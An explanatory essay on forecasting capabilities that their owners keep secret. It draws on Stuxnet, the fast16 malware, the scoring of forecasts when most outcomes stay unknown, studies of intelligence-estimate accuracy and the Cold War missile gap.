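# How to forecast capabilities that their owners hide

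## What a hidden capability is and why it is hard to forecast

A hidden capability is something an actor can do but keeps wholly or partly secret from outsiders. Governments and companies often hide the tools that matter most to their rivals. An intelligence agency may have a program that breaks into foreign computers or a method of reading another state's codes, and a company may run an AI model that it has not released. Forecasting a hidden capability means putting a probability on what its owner can do, using evidence that the owner has tried to keep scarce.

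Stuxnet, a well-documented case, was a computer worm built to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, traces the worm's control servers to November 2005 and the earliest recovered version to November 2007. Outsiders noticed the worm only on 17 June 2010, when the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported a later version.

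An observer in the years between had some clues. In September 2007 the Associated Press, in *U.S. Video Shows Simulated Hacker Attack* (2007), described a US government film in which commands from simulated hackers made a large turbine shake and throw off pieces. In January 2009 *The New York Times* reported that President Bush had authorised covert sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, and CBS News, in *Bush Rejected Israeli Plea To Raid Iran*, quoted the *Times* reporter, David Sanger, as saying that the plan "aims at destabilizing centrifuges". In February 2010 international inspectors reported that 11 of the 18 centrifuge groups in one part of Natanz were disconnected. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put the loss at about 1,000 machines, but Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the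 inspectors reported failure rates of up to ten per cent a year, which would mean up to about 870 breakages a year among the 8,692 machines installed at the peak. A careful observer could have been fairly sure that the United States was trying to sabotage the plant, and could have suspected software, but no public evidence pointed to this particular worm.

### Having, deploying and being seen

The dates of Stuxnet fall into separate stages, and outsiders learned of them in a different order from the one in which they happened.

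| Date | Event | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Makers register control servers | 2013 |
| November 2007 | Somebody sends a copy to a public virus-scanning service | 2013 |
| June 2009 | Makers release a new version, which infects its first target within a day | After the discovery in 2010 |
| Late 2009 or early 2010 | Iran replaces about 1,000 centrifuges | From February 2010, without the cause |
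| June 2010 | VirusBlokAda reports the worm | At once |

The capability required much more than writing code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the makers must have tested the attack on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines respond quite differently. They also needed to know the plant. Albright and colleagues point out that even the inspectors did not know which devices controlled the speed of the Natanz centrifuges. If the worm was meant for that plant, its makers had better information than the inspectors. All this preparation came before the first use, and the public could see no trace of it at the time.

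Deployment was nearly as quiet. The 2007 version waited about a month until the plant was running steadily. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the operators in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The 2009 version sped the rotors up by about a third for fifteen minutes, and a month later slowed them almost to a stop. Langner thinks the attackers avoided catastrophic damage on purpose, because Iran's engineers would have looked for a cause if hundreds of machines had failed together.

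Detection also came in stages. The November 2007 copy sat in a public collection for years without any antivirus company understanding it. The later version, which spread more aggressively and carried several Windows exploits and stolen digital certificates, gave the operation away. Langner thinks the earlier, more sophisticated attack might never have come to light without it.

The same thing happened over a longer period with fast16, a sabotage program that SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates to the summer of 2005. It made high-precision engineering and physics software produce slightly wrong results. Its name appeared in a 2017 leak of US National Security Agency files, and somebody had uploaded its main component to a public scanning service at around that time, but nobody publicly explained what it did until April 2026. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) judges it almost certainly state-sponsored,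 probably American, and says its owner used it against Iran. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) also considers Iran the likely target. The link to Iran is still partly an inference. SentinelLABS's best matches for the targeted software were three engineering packages, one of which, LS-DYNA, appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected weapons research.

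### The two frontiers and the lead

The public frontier is the best performance that outsiders can see demonstrated on a given date. The hidden frontier is the best performance that any actor has on that date, whether or not anyone has shown it. The hidden lead is the length of time by which the hidden frontier is ahead of the public one.

Stuxnet gives a rough measure of how long software that secretly sabotages a working industrial plant can stay hidden. The earliest known copy dates from November 2007, two years and seven months before the report of June 2010. Counting from the registration of the servers in 2005 adds another two years, but this doesn't prove that a working weapon existed then. The answer also depends on how the capability is defined. If the question is whether commands sent to a machine can wreck it at all, the American film had publicly shown this by September 2007,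 before the earliest known copy of Stuxnet.

A capability can stay hidden after it stops giving its owner a large lead. When outsiders analyzed Stuxnet in 2010, they learned that software could do subtle physical damage. From then on, fast16 no longer put its owner far ahead in that respect, although it stayed hidden for another sixteen years. Its lead in the narrower task of corrupting engineering calculations may have lasted much longer.

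The date a capability is discovered is easily mistaken for the date it first existed. SentinelLABS places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, which is correct only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery. The carrier program of fast16 has a build date of 30 August 2005, and Stuxnet's makers registered their servers nine weeks later, so the two projects may well have run at the same time.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

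Much of the evidence about state cyber tools concerns flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it.

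One of the flaws Stuxnet exploited was in how Windows handled shortcut files, the small icons that point to other files. A specially made shortcut on a USB stick could start the worm automatically. According to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), VirusBlokAda described the flaw on 17 June 2010, and Microsoft issued a warning on 16 July and a fix on 2 August. The exploit no longer worked on computers with the fix installed. Owners of exploits keep them secret partly because disclosure can lead to such fixes.

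Falliere and colleagues count four Windows flaws that the Stuxnet worm exploited and that Microsoft had not repaired when the worm was discovered. Others already knew about at least two of them. Another malicious program, Zlob, had used a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files as early as November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of a flaw in the Windows printing system in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft repaired it.

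Zero-days are a poor measure of a weapon like Stuxnet. The 2007 version used no Windows flaw and spread through infected project files for Siemens control software. Langner found that, on the industrial controllers, the worm relied on ordinary features of the product, which no quick repair could remove. The zero-days helped the later version spread, but the damage came from the makers' knowledge of the plant.

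### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster needs a starting point and a way to check the results. The starting point is usually a base rate, which is how often something has been true in comparable past cases. If three of ten similar claims about secret weapons turned out to be true, the base rate is 30 per cent, and the forecaster raises or lowers the estimate from there as evidence comes in.

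Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70 per cent probability, about seven in ten of them are true. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because someone who gives every claim the base rate may be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a likely claim from an unlikely one.

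The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that an agency holds a certain tool, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the agency has it and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with real knowledge should score lower than that over many questions.

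### How the task differs from ordinary forecasting

Someone who forecasts hidden capabilities may never learn whether they were right, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day. McDonald and colleagues report that there are other versions of Stuxnet that nobody has recovered, and they could not establish whether the 2007 version did any damage. Base rates are also less reliable, because they include only the cases that have surfaced. A count of sabotage programs from the mid-2000s, for example, would have missed fast16 until it surfaced two decades later.

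Outcomes are also more likely to be missing when a capability does not exist, because a captured program can prove that one exists but hardly anything can prove that one does not. Suppose that two of ten claims that an agency holds some tool are true, and that leaks confirm those two while the other eight stay open. A forecaster who gave 95 per cent to all ten gets a Brier score of 0.0025 on the two known outcomes, where lower is better. Another who gave all ten 20 per cent, the true overall rate, scores 0.64. If all ten answers were known, the first forecaster would score 0.72 and the second 0.16. Scoring forecasters only on exposed secrets therefore rewards those who overestimate how often hidden capabilities exist.

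A second difficulty is that the owner filters the evidence. Stuxnet's control servers posed as the websites of an internet advertising agency, and most of the dates embedded in the code of the 2007 version were unreliable and pointed to around 2001. Even the public demonstration of 2007 was filtered, since CNN, which obtained a video of the generator test, agreed to leave out certain details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Victims also filter evidence. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, and the head of its atomic agency said that his staff had stopped the virus before it did harm. Albright and colleagues, however, thought the inspectors' figures implied far more serious disruption if Stuxnet had struck the plant.

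Filtering does not always make a capability look smaller. In June 2012 Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet. Goldsmith (2012), in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, notes that the story relies on interviews with unnamed officials. Langner saw the officials as eager to boast, and speculates that someone on the American side may have seen benefits in showing the world what such a weapon could do. An outsider reading such a leak has to consider who gained from it.

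Finally, the owner reacts to being watched. Before installing itself, fast16 checked the computer for traces of more than a dozen security products and, unless its operator overrode the check, stopped if it found one. The 2007 version of Stuxnet also held back some of its modules on machines that ran certain security software. The best-defended networks, whose owners are the most likely to report an intrusion, may therefore show the fewest signs of one, so finding nothing on them is weaker evidence of absence than it seems.

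Measurements can also fail when the other side responds. Symantec monitored traffic to Stuxnet's control servers and counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. On 22 August its researchers noticed that new reports from Iran had stopped. They concluded that Iran had probably blocked the connections and that the worm was still spreading there. The traffic data alone would have suggested that the outbreak in Iran was over.

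### What the errors cost

Underestimating a hidden capability leaves defenders exposed. The staff at Natanz had little reason to suspect that software was causing a run of breakages, and Langner believes the attack was partly meant to make them doubt their own competence. After the worm was discovered, many experts recommended antivirus programs, security patches and keeping control systems off the internet. Langner regards this advice as proof that they had not understood the attack. The worm could reach isolated machines through contractors' laptops and USB sticks.

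An estimate that is too high also does harm, though the harm is harder to observe. It can lead a company to spend money on the wrong defences. fast16 spread through weak or default administrator passwords, which a company preoccupied with exotic state weapons may neglect. Overestimates can also feed an arms race, because a state that builds an offensive cyber programme to match a lead its rivals don't have wastes its money and gives them reason to worry. Langner suggests that Stuxnet's makers may have feared that an adversary would be the first to demonstrate such a weapon, as the Soviet Union had been first with the Sputnik satellite. By his count, roughly 30 nations had offensive cyber programmes in 2013.

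Overestimating a hidden capability and underestimating it do unequal harm, and it is better to account for that in the decision than in the probability. A power company may sensibly pay to guard against a weapon that has only a 10 per cent chance of existing, if the damage would be great enough. But if its analysts report 50 per cent to secure the budget, they mislead everyone else who uses the figure, including officials deciding whether to build a weapon of their own.

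## Writing a question that can be checked later

A minister might reasonably ask "How good are country X's cyber tools?", but no later discovery could show that the answer was wrong. The question combines four things: whether a tool exists, how well it works, how widely its owner can use it and whether the owner has used it. Outsiders may learn some of these but not others. For example, Symantec's researchers could show that the 2007 version of Stuxnet existed, but not whether it did any damage.

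### Splitting the question

It is better to ask about the four things separately, each with a threshold, a date and an agreed way to settle the answer. The table does this for one kind of tool, an exploit that gives control of a fully updated Windows server over the internet without a password.

| Subject | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | On 31 December 2027, does any agency of country X hold such an exploit? | A captured working copy, or an official document describing one |
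| Performance | On that date, does the exploit succeed in at least 80 per cent of attempts? | Tests by two independent laboratories, or the agency's own test records |
| Scale | On that date, can the agency control at least 1,000 such servers at once? | Logs from its control servers, or its internal records |
| Use | By that date, has the agency used the exploit on any server abroad? | Reports by two security companies that name the agency, or a court finding |

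The answers have to be consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives a 40 per cent chance that the exploit exists cannot give a 50 per cent chance that the agency has used it.

If a forecasting question has no threshold, people will argue about near misses. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, imagines an estimate that the Soviet Union will have 500 missiles of some type, when the true number is 510. Smith, a CIA analyst who helped produce the US agencies' joint estimates, thought most people would forgive an error of ten but could not say how large an error should count as wrong. An estimate of "at least 450" would have settled in advance which numbers counted as wrong.

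Dates matter as much. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) points out that reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a ruler had fallen "soon", but not about whether he had fallen by 31 December 2015. Friedman and Zeckhauser think predictions need a date but judgments about the present do not. Judgments about hidden capabilities need one too, because an exploit can stop working overnight when the software's maker issues a fix.

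A question about a secret capability also needs a second date, after which no more evidence counts, and a rule for how to answer if no evidence has been found by then. If the answer defaults to "no", the question becomes whether the capability will be discovered by that date. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the capability exists and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance that outsiders will discover it in time. The correct forecast is then 12 per cent. This is a legitimate question to ask, but 12 per cent is not the chance that the capability exists.

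Someone also has to judge the outcome, preferably without knowing what the forecasters said. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, used this method on published intelligence forecasts. One US estimate from 2007 held that outside actors were unlikely to be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq, but it set no threshold for "major". Five readers took the forecast to mean a probability between 70 and 85 per cent. The researchers then asked two experts, who had not seen the estimate, whether the claim had proved true. One said definitely not, and the other could not answer.

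The forecast should be a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US military chiefs put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. But they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how such phrases affect accuracy by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

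### What can settle a question, and when

Riehle (2025) notes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that physical facts such as missile ranges are among the easiest to check afterwards, while political decisions are among the hardest. Whether an agency holds a certain exploit is a fact of the first kind, because it has a definite answer, even though that answer is difficult to obtain.

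| Route | How long it tends to take | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic discovery | Years: over two and a half for Stuxnet, about twenty for fast16 | Finds mostly tools that somebody has used |
| Leak | No pattern: fast16's name leaked about 12 years after its build date | The leaker decides what comes out |
| Rediscovery by outsiders | Months to years | Shows that something is possible, not who can do it |
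| Disclosure by the owner | Immediate, decades late or never | The owner chooses what to show |
| Declassification | Usually decades | Agencies can withhold the most sensitive files |

A secret capability can become public much sooner through independent rediscovery than through disclosure by its owner. British government cryptographers worked out a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, by 1973. Academics published their own version within about four years, but the British government did not disclose its work until 1997.

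Governments can declassify records quickly when they want to. Lehner and colleagues could score the main findings of two US estimates within about four years. The normal wait is much longer. A 2009 presidential order automatically declassifies historically valuable US records after 25 years, but it lets agencies exempt files whose release would harm their codebreaking, which are often the files a forecaster of hidden capabilities needs. The table also includes only secrets that came out, so the typical secret probably lasts longer than the delays listed there.

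### Settlement bias

Proof that a capability does not exist is rare, so the questions that get answered are an unrepresentative sample of those forecasters asked. It took the 2003 invasion for American inspectors to establish that Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes.

Confirming a few absences is not enough to remove the bias. Suppose forecasters consider 100 suspected capabilities, of which 40 exist. Later, 12 of the 40 come to light and investigators confirm 3 of the 60 absences, leaving 85 questions open. One forecaster gives every capability a 90 per cent chance of existing, and another gives each 40 per cent, which is the true rate.

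On the 15 settled questions, the first forecaster's Brier score is (12 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 15, or 0.17, and the second's is (12 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 15, or 0.32. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster, who exaggerates, seems to be well ahead. If all 100 answers were known, the second would score better.

| Forecaster | Score on the 15 settled questions | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
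| Always says 90 per cent | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Always says 40 per cent | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The bias also gives honest forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) notes that forecasters still do best by reporting honestly even when checks are unlikely, as long as the chance of a check is constant. Here the chance depends on whether the capability exists. A question has a 30 per cent chance of being settled if it does (12 of 40) and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't (3 of 60). If a forecaster believes that a capability exists with probability *p*, the report with the best expected score is 0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). Someone who believes 40 per cent should report 80, and someone who believes 10 per cent should report 40.

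In principle, a scorer could correct for this by giving each confirmed absence more weight. In the example, each confirmed absence would count as 20 cases and each discovery as three and a third, and the scores would return to 0.49 and 0.24. But outsiders do not know the two rates, and just three confirmed absences, which could be a matter of chance, would carry 60 per cent of the total weight.

### Partial remedies

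A proxy question bears on the hidden question and will settle soon, whatever the answer. For example, "Will security companies report at least five zero-days used by country X during 2027?" will settle in early 2028. Such questions are the only practical way to build a track record quickly. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent skill from lucky guesses. If only 15 in every 100 questions about secrets settle, a forecaster would have to answer nearly 700 to have 100 that settle.

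Proxy questions test only part of what the forecaster needs to know. A 12 per cent chance that a tool will come to light could mean a 40 per cent chance that it exists and a 30 per cent chance that it will be discovered if it does, or it could mean 80 and 15 per cent. It is also unclear whether people who do well on short-term questions do well on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, still treats the link between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question.

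A conditional forecast is scored only if a specified event happens. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a tool from country X will contain a zero-day for a particular phone, if a security company captures such a tool before 2030. This avoids penalising anyone when no tool turns up, but Smith complained long ago that the condition often never occurs. The condition occurring can also be evidence about the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts more deaths if a government orders people to wear masks, because governments are more likely to do so in a bad epidemic. Similarly, captured tools may come mostly from careless operators, so a good forecast about them may be a poor guide to the tools that nobody catches.

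Forecasters can also seal their estimates now and have them scored when the records are released. A sealed estimate doesn't depend on memory, which is unreliable. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which political analysts remembered their old forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been. An archive can also show what an agency lacked, such as a list of the systems it had failed to break into, so it may settle both kinds of answer at once. However, forecasters must wait decades to learn about their mistakes, and the agency may destroy or withhold the crucial files.

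Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters without anyone ever learning the true answer. Karger and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. If everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the true one. Everyone could instead settle on the same lazy guess, but they argue that this becomes a losing strategy if the participants know that at least one of them always forecasts carefully, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

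In a June 2021 test of the idea, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another, the reciprocal group, competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

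This is encouraging, but the questions were about public facts. Lehmann also points out that the participants predicted a separate panel of experts, whereas the method as proposed has comparable groups predict each other. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding forecasts that nobody can check and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak.

Secrecy worsens the main weakness of reciprocal scoring, which is that a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5 per cent. But if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a classified document, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 95 per cent. Reciprocal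 scoring also can't correct an error shared by the whole group. If skilled forecasters have learned from exposed secrets to expect too many hidden capabilities, the method will reward others for making the same mistake.

### The dispute over scoring intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies face all these problems, and many have decided not to track the accuracy of their forecasts. According to Riehle, the office that oversees the US agencies grades a random sample of reports each year for sourcing, logic, clarity and other standards. The graders normally leave out accuracy because it is too hard to determine.

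Smith set out the classic case against a general score. By 1969 the joint estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgments. Smith thought that most were too easy to count and that many could never be checked because the facts were unavailable. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people judging one estimate a day could have kept up. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would have taken five or six, but their point still holds. They also answer the complaint about easy questions by arguing that agencies should compare only analysts who work on similar problems, just as nobody compares the survival rates of heart surgeons with those of orthopaedic surgeons.

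Another objection is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. Riehle quotes an Estonian commander who told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description." If the chief warns of a war and the army's preparations deter it, the warning looks false. Lehner and colleagues answer that agencies could test this hypothesis by comparing forecasts that influenced policy with forecasts that did not. The problem is smaller when forecasting whether a capability exists than whether it will be used, because a warning may persuade country X not to use an exploit, but X will still have it.

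The main argument for scoring is that experts are poor judges of their own record. In one study that Lehner and colleagues cite, doctors who were 80 per cent sure of a pneumonia diagnosis were right about 18 per cent of the time. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that without a full record, one conspicuous mistake can ruin a good analyst's reputation. But scoring covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. When British officials reviewed 36 of their assessments in 1951, they could not yet settle eight, and they noted that they had missed the North Korean attack on South Korea altogether.

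Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some estimates will never be settled. They point out that baseball teams still measure batting, which they can do well, even though they measure fielding badly. That is a fair answer for most intelligence subjects, but it is weaker for hidden capabilities. There, the missing results are mostly cases where the capability did not exist, and scoring only the settled questions can rank the worse forecaster first. They also suggest entering an outcome as 0.5 when the evaluators think it as likely as not. If the evaluators did that for all 85 open questions in the example, the 40 per cent forecaster would score 0.06 and the exaggerator 0.16, where lower is better, but someone who said 50 per cent every time would beat both with 0.04.

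An agency that wants a fairer score could pick a random sample of its old estimates and fund investigations to settle them, including any that now look like false alarms. Some would remain unresolved, but the choice of which to investigate would no longer depend on what was already known.

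## How accurate intelligence estimates have been

Outside researchers have scored some of the estimates that agencies don't score themselves. The accuracy they found ranges from excellent to worse than guessing, largely because they studied different people answering different kinds of questions. A forecaster of hidden capabilities has to decide which results apply.

### Forecasts of public events

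The best result comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability out of ten, and two outside experts later judged what had happened. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the 1,943 numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, and a few more for other reasons, which left 1,514.

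In 94 per cent of these forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Their Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better, while someone who gave every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. When the researchers restored the ambiguous cases and counted them as partial outcomes, the score rose only to 0.090. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75 per cent to 90, every 90 to 100, and so on down the scale would have cut the average gap between forecast and frequency from about 13 percentage points to 5.

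Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that this success would carry over to other subjects. They point out that 96 per cent of the forecasts extended less than a year ahead, and that the analysts answered more than half of them almost perfectly, which suggests that many were easy. One published example gives a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries will decide to launch a war in the next six months. Most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so an analyst can do well on such questions by predicting no change.

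American analysts did much worse on a harder set of questions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports. The reports used words instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on the same questions. On average, the reports' implied probabilities were off by 42 percentage points and the market's prices by 30. Of the 29 events that the reports seemed to give more than a 60 per cent chance, only 11 happened.

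The evidence that the market beat the reports is weaker than it looks. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed the data and found that the five readers' own forecasts, made alone before opening the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. The readers' estimates of what a report implied also tended to follow what they already believed. Some of the error attributed to the reports may therefore have come from turning vague prose into numbers, but a policymaker who read the reports would have had the same difficulty interpreting them.

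*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) is the largest study and reports the worst accuracy. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, and collected 63,130 judgments. Most of the questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less than 60 per cent of the time, and when the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

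These were quick answers to a survey, so they don't measure the error rate of finished intelligence. But they do show how accurate analysts' first guesses are, and Friedman found a bias in them that matters for hidden capabilities. Some officials estimated the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, while others answered the same question with the groups reversed. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Over 280 such questions, they added up to 110 per cent, because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

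Questions about secret tools are nearly always phrased as "Does country X have this?", which invites the same error. One remedy is to ask half of a panel whether X has the tool and the other half whether X lacks it. If the average answers are 60 and 50 per cent, the forecaster can divide 60 by their sum, 110, to get a probability of about 55 per cent that X has the tool.

The Canadian forecasts were underconfident and the NATO officials' judgments were overconfident, so they need opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes would have moved a 75 per cent forecast up to 90, while Friedman advises treating a 90 per cent judgment as closer to 60. The Canadians were specialists who wrote about their own regions, answered to managers and expected sceptical readers. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects, alone and with little at stake. It makes sense to discount a single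 official's confident remark much more than a specialist office's reviewed forecast, and not to make anyone's probabilities more or less extreme without knowing their record.

### Judgments about nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer match for hidden capabilities, because governments try to conceal them. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined close to 200 US intelligence judgments from 1957 to 1966 about which countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable judgments were correct, but about a fifth of the total were too vague to test.

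The average combines two periods of very different accuracy. According to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the agencies were right 49 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958 and 87 per cent of the time from 1960 on. Most of the early errors were false alarms. In those two years the agencies predicted 32 times that a country would seek the bomb, and were right 14 times. They treated 14 claims as certain, and 6 of those were true.

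Miller thinks the forecasts improved because the agencies learned from their early failures. Satellites probably do not explain the improvement, because it was greatest for countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which American satellites were not watching for nuclear work. But the agencies were late to detect Israel's hidden weapons programme, and their judgments about Israel became less accurate after 1958. Much of the overall improvement therefore came from no longer suspecting countries that had little to hide.

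Writing for Good Authority in 2018, Bollfrass reports from a study of Cold War archives that US and British estimates of foreign nuclear programmes had an even better record, and were right well over 90 per cent of the time. West and East German estimates were wrong about half the time. Bollfrass also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The agencies were less accurate about large and complex programmes and those that relied on imports, but more accurate where international inspectors worked, even if the inspectors saw only declared sites.

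An agency can have a high overall success rate and still underestimate many weapons programmes. Suppose it makes 200 estimates, 160 about countries with no programme and 40 about countries with one. Ten estimates are too low and one is too high. The agency is right 94.5 per cent of the time, but it has underestimated a quarter of the real programmes.

Miller's false alarms and Bollfrass's underestimates mostly concern different questions. Analysts predict who will seek a weapon by looking at which countries could build one and have a reason to. Many countries meet both conditions and never try, so this method produces false alarms. Analysts judge how far a secret programme has got by starting from the parts they have seen, which tends to produce underestimates because the owner has hidden other parts. The periods also differ, since Miller's false alarms are concentrated in the late 1950s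 and Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio begins in the 1960s.

The same distinction applies to cyber tools. Analysts who use budgets and motives to list the states that might have a certain exploit will probably list too many, while analysts who judge what a known hacking unit can do from its captured tools will probably miss some of its capabilities.

### The missile gap

The best-documented misjudgment of a hidden arsenal was of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, US intelligence agencies predicted from 1954 to early 1957 that the first Soviet ICBMs would be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in the second half of 1957, the agencies moved the expected date up to 1958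 or 1959. In December 1957, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961.

By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 Soviet missiles on launchers. The true number was four. The analysts who wrote the estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), had little direct evidence, so they asked what the Soviet leaders would want. They calculated that a force able to cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, so they assumed a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or strike first if one seemed imminent. A once-secret history by two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, adds that the low figure of 140 matched the output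 of one factory and the high figure of 200 that of two.

Intelligence analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better model. They could not have discovered that decision by calculating what the Soviet Union needed or could produce.

The agencies disagreed, often in line with their own interests. In another estimate in 1960, the US Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers by mid-1961 and the Air Force about 200, with the CIA in between. Bird and Bird observe that the most extreme figures came from the service likely to gain most from a large Soviet threat. But even the lowest figure was about 12 times too high, so the range of estimates didn't indicate how large the error was.

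Both camps could also find support in the same evidence. Garthoff describes a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had technical problems. The Air Force thought it worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

Meanwhile the search for Soviet launch sites kept failing. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the known test range and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that 500 operational missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of this. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the photographs could not settle the argument.

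Two new sources settled the question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The first was Corona, a secret series of photographic satellites. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. The second was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who reported in spring 1961 that very few ICBMs were operational and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

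In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the reasons now public. Analysts had learned what a launch site looked like by studying the Soviet test ranges, and they had good coverage of more than half the territory where sites were most likely. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected areas were empty.

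A rough calculation shows why this coverage was persuasive. The new complexes seem to have had about eight launchers each, so a force of 140 would have needed at least 17 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in the half that analysts had covered, analysts would have had less than a one in 100,000 chance of missing all 17. The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union did not choose sites to avoid the satellites and that analysts could recognise a site when they saw one.

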